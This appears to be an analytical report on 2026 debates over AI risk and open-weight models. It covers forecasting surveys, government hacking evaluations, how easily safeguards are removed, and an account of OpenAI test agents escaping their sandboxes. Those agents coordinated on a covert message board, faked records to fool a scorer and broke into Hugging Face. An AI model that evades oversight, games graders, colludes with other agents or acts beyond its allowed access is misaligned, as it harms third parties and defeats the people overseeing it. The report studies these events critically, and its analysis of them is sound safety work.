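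The camps also differ in whom they trust. Of the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Soares and Paul Christiano, had halved theirs. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question said it would make no difference to them. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so there was little reason to follow them in either direction. The sceptics would have paid attention if the median superforecaster had reached 5%.

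Following one's peers can be sensible, because careful people who suddenly change their minds have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is the likelier explanation for what they found, but people may also follow their peers to fit in, and the study can't distinguish between the two. Under either explanation, the finding suggests that one side's experts will have difficulty persuading the other side. Ten alignment researchers who all put the risk at 20%, or ten open-source developers who all put it at zero, also may not have reached their estimates independently, because they have been listening to one another.

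### Who ends up in each camp

Any average of "expert opinion" is also hard to interpret, because people's beliefs about the risk influence which group they join. People who think AI could kill everyone have a much stronger reason to become alignment researchers than people who think this is nonsense. The high estimates among alignment researchers may therefore reflect the beliefs that drew them to the work more than what they learned from it. Similarly, people who decided that publishing powerful models was reckless would mostly have stopped or never started, so those who still publish them will tend to think it is safe, whether or not it is.

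An extreme example comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed people at a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard University about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who filled in questionnaires both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment. This figure does not represent the view of Harvard as a whole, since people who go to such an event are likely to be interested in the danger already.

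Selection bias is harder to see in a survey sent to a whole profession, but it can be just as strong. Suppose 20% of the 1,090 people Field invited were very worried about AI. If a quarter of them had replied but only 6.5% of the others had, very worried people would have given about 55 of the 111 responses, so their share would have appeared to be about half. Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. They could also have been less likely to respond, for instance if safety researchers are tired of questionnaires. With a response rate of 10%, the bias could be large in either direction.

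Past accuracy would be a better guide to whom to believe than the number of people on each side, but so far it doesn't favour anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025, and superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists were closer, but predicting a mathematics result is very different from predicting whether humanity will survive. The institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* that it will use the questions that resolve by 2030 to check whether people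 who predict well over five to eight years also hold different views about the long-term risk.

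## Tests of open-weight models

Evaluators can measure some things that forecasters have to guess, such as how well an open model can hack or how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory. Nearly all of these tests concern misuse, so they help much more in deciding whether to publish weights than in predicting whether AI will escape human control.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It gives both the same tasks, finds the earlier closed model whose results an open model matches, and counts the months between their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, and to DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

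One set of tests had 70 short tasks. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require a specialist with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it was four months behind. The other tests simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which put it almost seven months behind.

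The headline range of four to seven months therefore reflects results from two kinds of test, not a margin of error. It also leaves out a worse result on the simulated network, where V4-Pro did less well than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was released, so V4-Pro's lag on this test must have been longer than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has trouble carrying out a long plan.

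The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, but used a more elaborate method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) relies on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together, from the pattern of successes and failures. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

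p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI presents the results on a scale where 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 200 points better has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves the task 76% of the time, while a model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1 and solves it 91% of the time. CAISI can then look for an earlier American model with a similar score.

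By this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking but similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It was therefore four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, which fits Lambert's expectation that open models will keep up better in hacking than in other fields. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of four to eight months for the general gap, taken from outside data.

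How far an open-weight model appears to lag can depend heavily on the test. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public set of software problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On a private test that CAISI wrote, the scores were 42% and 61%, and GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. Private tests are probably a better guide, because a model may have seen public problems during training. On three sets of problems from school mathematics contests, all five models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95%, so those tests can't reveal a lag.

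A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Suppose the best closed models improve by 10 points a month and open models are four months behind, a difference of 40 points. If progress doubles to 20 points a month and the lag stays at four months, the difference grows to 80 points. People who think the gap is widening and people who think it is narrowing could both be right if one group means ability and the other means time.

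In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. CAISI compared them with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to write code that exploits each flaw, and it scores more for exploits that give an attacker more power. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. AISI warned that its estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump.

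Both governments also compare an open model that anyone can use with closed-model abilities that most people can't reach. CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safety systems switched off, but the public gets them with those systems on. An attacker who could never get past the filters on Opus 4.6 therefore gains more from GLM-5.2 than a four-month lag suggests. AISI also estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although more attempts don't help much if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

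Other features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The simulated network has no staff defending it, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench it never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models produced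 one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this last result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But it also reports that GLM-5.3, a newer open model from Z.ai, scored 54% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 result is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the best open models had become.

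### Whether access helps people do harm

A developer who wants to know how dangerous an open model could become has to test more than the version it plans to publish, because other people will retrain it. OpenAI tried to account for this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles.

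The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is a better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions. It also fits the marginal-risk framework, since it compares the release with what people could already get. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result depends on how well it imitated an attacker. Someone with better training methods in 2027 could get more out of the same weights, which OpenAI can't withdraw. The study also measured how well a model answers, but a person may not be able to act on a good answer.

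A randomised trial can test that directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models of mid-2025. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks chosen to represent the practical skills needed to make a virus.

Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core series of tasks, a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. In the clearest case, growing cells, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95%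 interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that 2025 chatbots could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence that the models didn't help, because a trial of this size would probably not have detected a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to 13%. Participants with some training might have gained more or less than beginners did.

The result contrasts with the models' test scores. AISI reports that models outperform people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at working out why an experiment failed. Laboratory work evidently takes more than knowing the answer. Kapoor and colleagues had suggested this in 2024, when they doubted that information was the main obstacle to a biological attack. But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and it can't show what a beginner could do with later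 ones. If open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, they had probably caught up with the tested models by early 2026.

A model that completes a simulated attack on a network has done the work itself, while a model that answers biology questions would still need a person to do the lab work. This is one reason to take hacking scores more seriously than biology scores, since there is less of a gap between the test and a real effect.

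### Safeguards that survive a download

Once people can download a model, the main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. People with the weights can often undo this training easily.

Even without tampering, refusal training works unevenly. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, and publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. The model seems to have learned to react to stated bad intentions more than to dangerous work. This is hard to avoid because defenders also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

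CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only how the model responds to requests and did not remove the safeguards. A determined attacker may be able to remove them, since the preprint that MIT Technology Review mentioned in October 2026 found that no current protection withstands every kind of tampering.

Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), of EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

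The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Filtering did not visibly damage unrelated abilities. This is probably the most encouraging result for people who want open models to be both useful and safe. But as Tse and colleagues warn, a user can still supply the missing material in a document, and these models could use it. They were also far smaller than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights. A larger model might work out more of what the filter removed, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

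Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of the knowledge. In 2026, AE Studio, which does AI safety research, worked with Anthropic on modular training, which aims to keep a chosen kind of knowledge in a separate part of the network. In principle, a developer could then give that part only to approved users and publish the rest. For open models, this helps only if the knowledge stays in the separate part, so the published part would have to pass the same kind of retraining test as the filtered models.

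According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot filtered material on cyberattacks out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

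The most likely explanation is that hacking depends less on specialized knowledge than biology does. Developers can filter out papers about dangerous viruses, and a model can't easily reinvent the experiments they describe. But a model that understands ordinary software well can often work out how to break it, and removing everything useful for hacking would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming. Moonshot's result is therefore consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that filtering's success in biology may not carry over to hacking, the field where open models are closest to the frontier.

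### GLM-5.3: a staged release and its critics

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from further training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend its ability to exploit them to grow so much. On its page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says hacking ability developed "faster than we expected".

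The table shows scores that Z.ai published. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can exploit them. The ExploitGym figures are the share of 869 tasks solved within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
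| ExploitGym | 4.5% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 28.4% | 33.7% |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. This should suit defenders, who mainly need to find flaws so they can repair them. But its exploitation scores had more than doubled since June. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

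The doubling shows how quickly a test of an open model can become misleading. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, anyone could already download the weights Z.ai used to make GLM-5.3. Few outsiders have Z.ai's computing power or training methods, but a government might. OpenAI tried to address this problem by retraining gpt-oss before releasing it.

Z.ai staged the release, holding back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls. It presented the release as helping defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It admitted that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them.

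Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. He saw it as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open models in a more sophisticated way. The delay gave defenders some time, but only two weeks, compared with the months that Mythos Preview's selected users had.

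Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs the model on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

On 29 September, about a month after the weights came out, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The report concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the abilities available to malicious hackers, though defenders can benefit too.

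Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability is well supported. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By AISI's method, the lag was therefore a little over four months when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and nearly five when it released the weights. Open models had thus nearly matched the April jump in ability within the usual time.

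The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which the headline of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes as cheating. This behaviour is somewhat relevant to whether people can control such models, but breaking a rule to get an answer is very different from resisting human control.

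Anthropic's comparison of safeguards is less informative than it looks. Claude's safeguards can keep working because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Even if Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse every one of Anthropic's requests, people could have retrained it to comply. Better refusals would have had some value, since they would have stopped lazy or unskilled attackers for a while. But the report's main complaint applies to publishing the weights of any model this good at hacking, however carefully its developer trains it to refuse.

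Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. A Newsroom America article from October 2026 describes the report as part of a dispute with large commercial interests on both sides, in which Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants more open American models. OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. These interests are a good reason to look for independent tests, and the results from Japan and Irregular point in the same direction as Anthropic's.

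Nathan Lambert made the most substantial objection on 6 October. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability people had feared in Mythos, and that its weights had been public for over a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April, with more security incidents but no sudden collapse. In his view, those who warned about open models had made a testable prediction that was on course to fail.

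Lambert is right to ask for predictions that could be proved wrong, and some of the warnings he quotes were strong. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. But Anthropic's September report claims only that attackers have gained significant new abilities, and a month without a disaster doesn't refute that. Attacks take time to prepare, and victims may not notice them for months. People who run a model privately leave no logs with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

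The defenders' head start also weakens his conclusion about April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 flaws in important software. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work. The head start may partly explain the calm after GLM-5.3's release, which would be an argument for keeping the most capable models closed at first.

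Many serious software flaws came to light later in October, and on the 30th Lambert partly revised his view. He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it". He accepted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

He still thinks people overestimate what a single exploit can do, and gives an example from the research group Epoch AI. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to make a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have needed to get victims to visit the page. But the example also supports the other side, because a research group made a working attack on a popular browser with a model that anyone can download.

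## What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, though nobody had told them to break in. Z.ai used the same test, among others, to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models. People on both sides of the dispute cite the breach as evidence. Outsiders know much more about it than about most cyberattacks because OpenAI kept the agents' written reasoning.

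### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran them without some of the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around both restrictions for weeks. On 12 May, during training, one agent left a note for others in a shared system for installing software. By late May, an OpenAI team had noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. But when the shared system broke down in early July, the leaders who handled the breakdown did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the system, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed.

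An ExploitGym task gives an agent a known flaw in a program and asks it to use that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of hidden data. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they set up on 8 July. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one.

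OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

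On 10 July some agents turned to Hugging Face, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. By the next afternoon they were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part. In its first public statement, OpenAI said that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main motive was to understand the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its flag. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the attack did not raise their scores.

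Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One stopped because Hugging Face had nothing to do with its assignment, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase quickly joined in.

The researchers took no payment, but their investigation had important limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and agreed that the company could remove confidential information. They couldn't question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity, and they did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research systems. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read most of it. They found that it often adopted the agents' point of view, so their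 report may be too favorable to the agents.

### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the real attack code they had to submit. The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days and sent no sensitive data outside the company.

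Some accounts exaggerate what the open model did. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using the model, but the company says it started using GLM-5.2 after the alarm. The model also didn't reveal who was responsible. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Delangue's belief that his team had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" could get involved, but no humans had initiated it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

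OpenAI has since blocked all access to the unreleased model, even for its own researchers. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security teams.

### The alignment researchers' reading

Safety researchers had warned for years that something like this would happen, but according to Fortune (2026), people often dismissed those warnings as hypothetical or alarmist before July. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that the researchers were right. Critics of the paperclip thought experiment had argued that language models don't have goals because they only imitate human text. Alexander replies that companies now also train these models to complete tasks, which gives them goals based on success. One can object that the agents were only following OpenAI's instruction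 to pass a test. Alexander thinks misalignment was always going to look like that, since the AI in the paperclip story also does what it is told.

OpenAI gave the agents the aim of passing and told them to use only the intended flaw, but it did not give them the aim of deceiving the scorer or helping hundreds of other agents to do so. Alexander's reading explains why agents carried on after recognising that they had gone too far. It also fits the experiments on reward-seeking, since the agents put so much effort into guessing what the grader would reward. OpenAI's review found that prying into test systems and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the unreleased model. Some agents gave up on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

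Other facts fit this reading less well. Some agents deliberately crashed their own runs to get information for the others, which is odd if they were trying to protect themselves. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, but in the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse.

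Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who is worried about misalignment, warned his allies not to claim too much. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Shlegeris suspected some of the models had no alignment training. If so, the breach can't show that such training fails.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, rejects the idea of AI going rogue. She thinks basic engineering practices would have prevented the breach, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. She is probably right that better engineering would have stopped the agents. But alignment researchers worry about why the agents attempted the breach, which weak security doesn't explain.

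The writer Richard Hanania compares the tests to crashing cars without seatbelts or airbags and concluding that cars are unsafe. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), he accepts there are reasons for concern but thinks people undersell the case for optimism. OpenAI's figures give him some support. When the company repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

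These results suggest that ordinary precautions work well on current models. But crash tests take place on closed tracks, and this incident damaged another company. A hundredfold reduction is also hard to interpret when agents influence one another. It would have left about seven of the 700 agents if each had acted independently. With influence, the group might never have formed, or a single agent might have been enough to start a message board that drew in the rest.

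### The open-source reading

Delangue drew a different lesson, saying in OpenAI's announcement that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He wants every defender to have broad access to AI, and he told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open-source security tools, days after many of them signed the July letter supporting open weights. David Sacks argued that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty.

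The Next Web describes the events behind this reading, in which closed US models broke into Hugging Face, closed US models refused its requests for help, and it had to use an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI had kept its weights private, but that did not make Hugging Face any safer. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May without understanding them, and the company did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face had gone public. Anyone who argues that powerful AI is safest inside a few careful companies has to explain these events.

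The open-source reading leaves out why the closed models refused. According to the newsletter Platformer, the Trump administration had made American companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of releasing them. A government could change that condition without anyone publishing weights, and OpenAI's programme for trusted security teams offers another way around the refusals. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and made the more modest recommendation that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

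It also leaves out that OpenAI could take the model out of use afterwards, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar abilities soon.

Alexander accuses Delangue of spin for sharing posts that credited GLM-5.2 with a "heroic stand". In his view, OpenAI's agents achieved all their goals and left before the open model had done anything. This isn't quite right either, since Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs had ended and the rest had found little that would help them trick the scorer. But Alexander is right that GLM-5.2 investigated the attack after the fact, so its success is better evidence that open models help victims understand attacks than that they help stop them.

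OpenAI and Hugging Face both had an interest in how people saw the breach. Hugging Face gains if developers prefer open models, and it asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) describes the breach as a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, but says the breach has real and much more general implications.

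The readings are mostly compatible because Alexander's is about control and Delangue's is mainly about who should have access to AI. Someone could consistently conclude that the agents were misaligned, that OpenAI was careless, and that publishing the unreleased model's weights would have made things worse.

### Whether anyone changed their estimate

Some people changed their minds. In Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), a writer who used to agree with most points of view on AI now thinks that AIs "are already out of control". *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that companies can't regulate themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the industry might have to pace the development of AI.

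None of them gave a new probability, and the best-known people on each side seem not to have changed their views. Delangue still put the chance of extinction "close to zero" in November, four months after the agents attacked his company. Alexander said that none of it was conceptually new, and found it hard to understand people who had been surprised. The clearest change in an estimate was towards lower risk. By Alexander's calculation, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points, because over a thousand employees of AI companies had responded by signing a letter in favour of being able to slow AI down.

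How far the breach should move an estimate depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were going to stay under control. To use invented numbers, take somebody who puts the risk of losing control at 1%. Suppose they think a breach like this was 90% likely in a world heading for loss of control, and 30% likely in a world that isn't. Their estimate should rise to

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 3%.

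If they think careless companies would have produced such a breach 80% of the time even in the safe world, the estimate rises only to 1.1%. Someone who starts at 20% would go to 43% with the lower figure and 22% with the higher one. Khlaaf's explanation, that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, supports the higher figure. Alexander's view that the breach was entirely predictable also supports it, if he would have predicted the breach whether or not AI eventually escapes control.

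### Attacks by people

In the other incidents of 2026, people used AI on purpose. In early July, attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government in 12 waves over about four days. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, their system ran up to eight agents at once and mapped 21 connected government systems. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* relays reports that the agents took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then reportedly moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Neither Taiwan nor Dream, the Israeli company that discovered the operation, named the attackers.

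Calling the attack "fully autonomous" seems to be an exaggeration. When Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed it in August, the ministry described manual work combined with help from AI agents, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The attack is also weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears, because its open-source components were two agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. Such platforms let a model take actions and can work with closed or open models.

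Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked attacks to open models more directly on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking frameworks, which security professionals had built to test defences, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The agency warned that AI leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect basic security, but it did not claim that AI has made established security practices obsolete.

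The critics of open weights were right that criminals would use open models in significant numbers. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that such models were giving attackers more options outside monitored services. Lambert was right that the result would be more incidents rather than a sudden collapse. The illegal resellers are a problem for both sides, because they give criminals access to closed models even though the weights are private, but a company can still cut off a reseller it catches.

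The agency's finding that the tools add no new abilities is also less reassuring than it sounds. If anyone can now carry out in an afternoon an attack that used to take a skilled hacker a week, there will be more attacks, even if they all use old methods. Better security would help, but many of the organisations that lacked it before AI still lack it.

### What incidents can and can't show

Nobody can observe how many attacks there would have been in the autumn of 2026 without open models. The rise in attacks began in September, just after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, but attackers were also getting better hacking frameworks and resold access to closed models. Suppose AI-assisted attacks rose from 100 to 150 a month, and attackers would have carried out 40 of the extra 50 with resold access if there had been no open models. Open models would then be responsible for only ten of the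 extra 50. The NCSC's finding doesn't separate attacks that depended on open models from those that would have happened anyway, so it can't establish the marginal risk of publishing weights.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that investigators often can't tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was involved. Sophos, a security company, could prove AI involvement in one case only because the attackers had left their software on a device it could examine. The company thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show directly.

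Incidents inside AI companies are also hard to count because companies may not have to disclose them. Platformer notes that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much as it did. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Without such records, a company that looks carefully and reports honestly can appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Private users of open-weight models are even less likely to report that an agent has misbehaved, so open models don't necessarily behave better just because the best-known cases come from closed laboratories.

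Incidents that do come to light are also easy to misclassify. Hugging Face first suspected that somebody had attacked it using either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. If OpenAI had not recognised its own agents, the largest known case of AI acting against its developer's intentions might now be classified as misuse, possibly of an open model.

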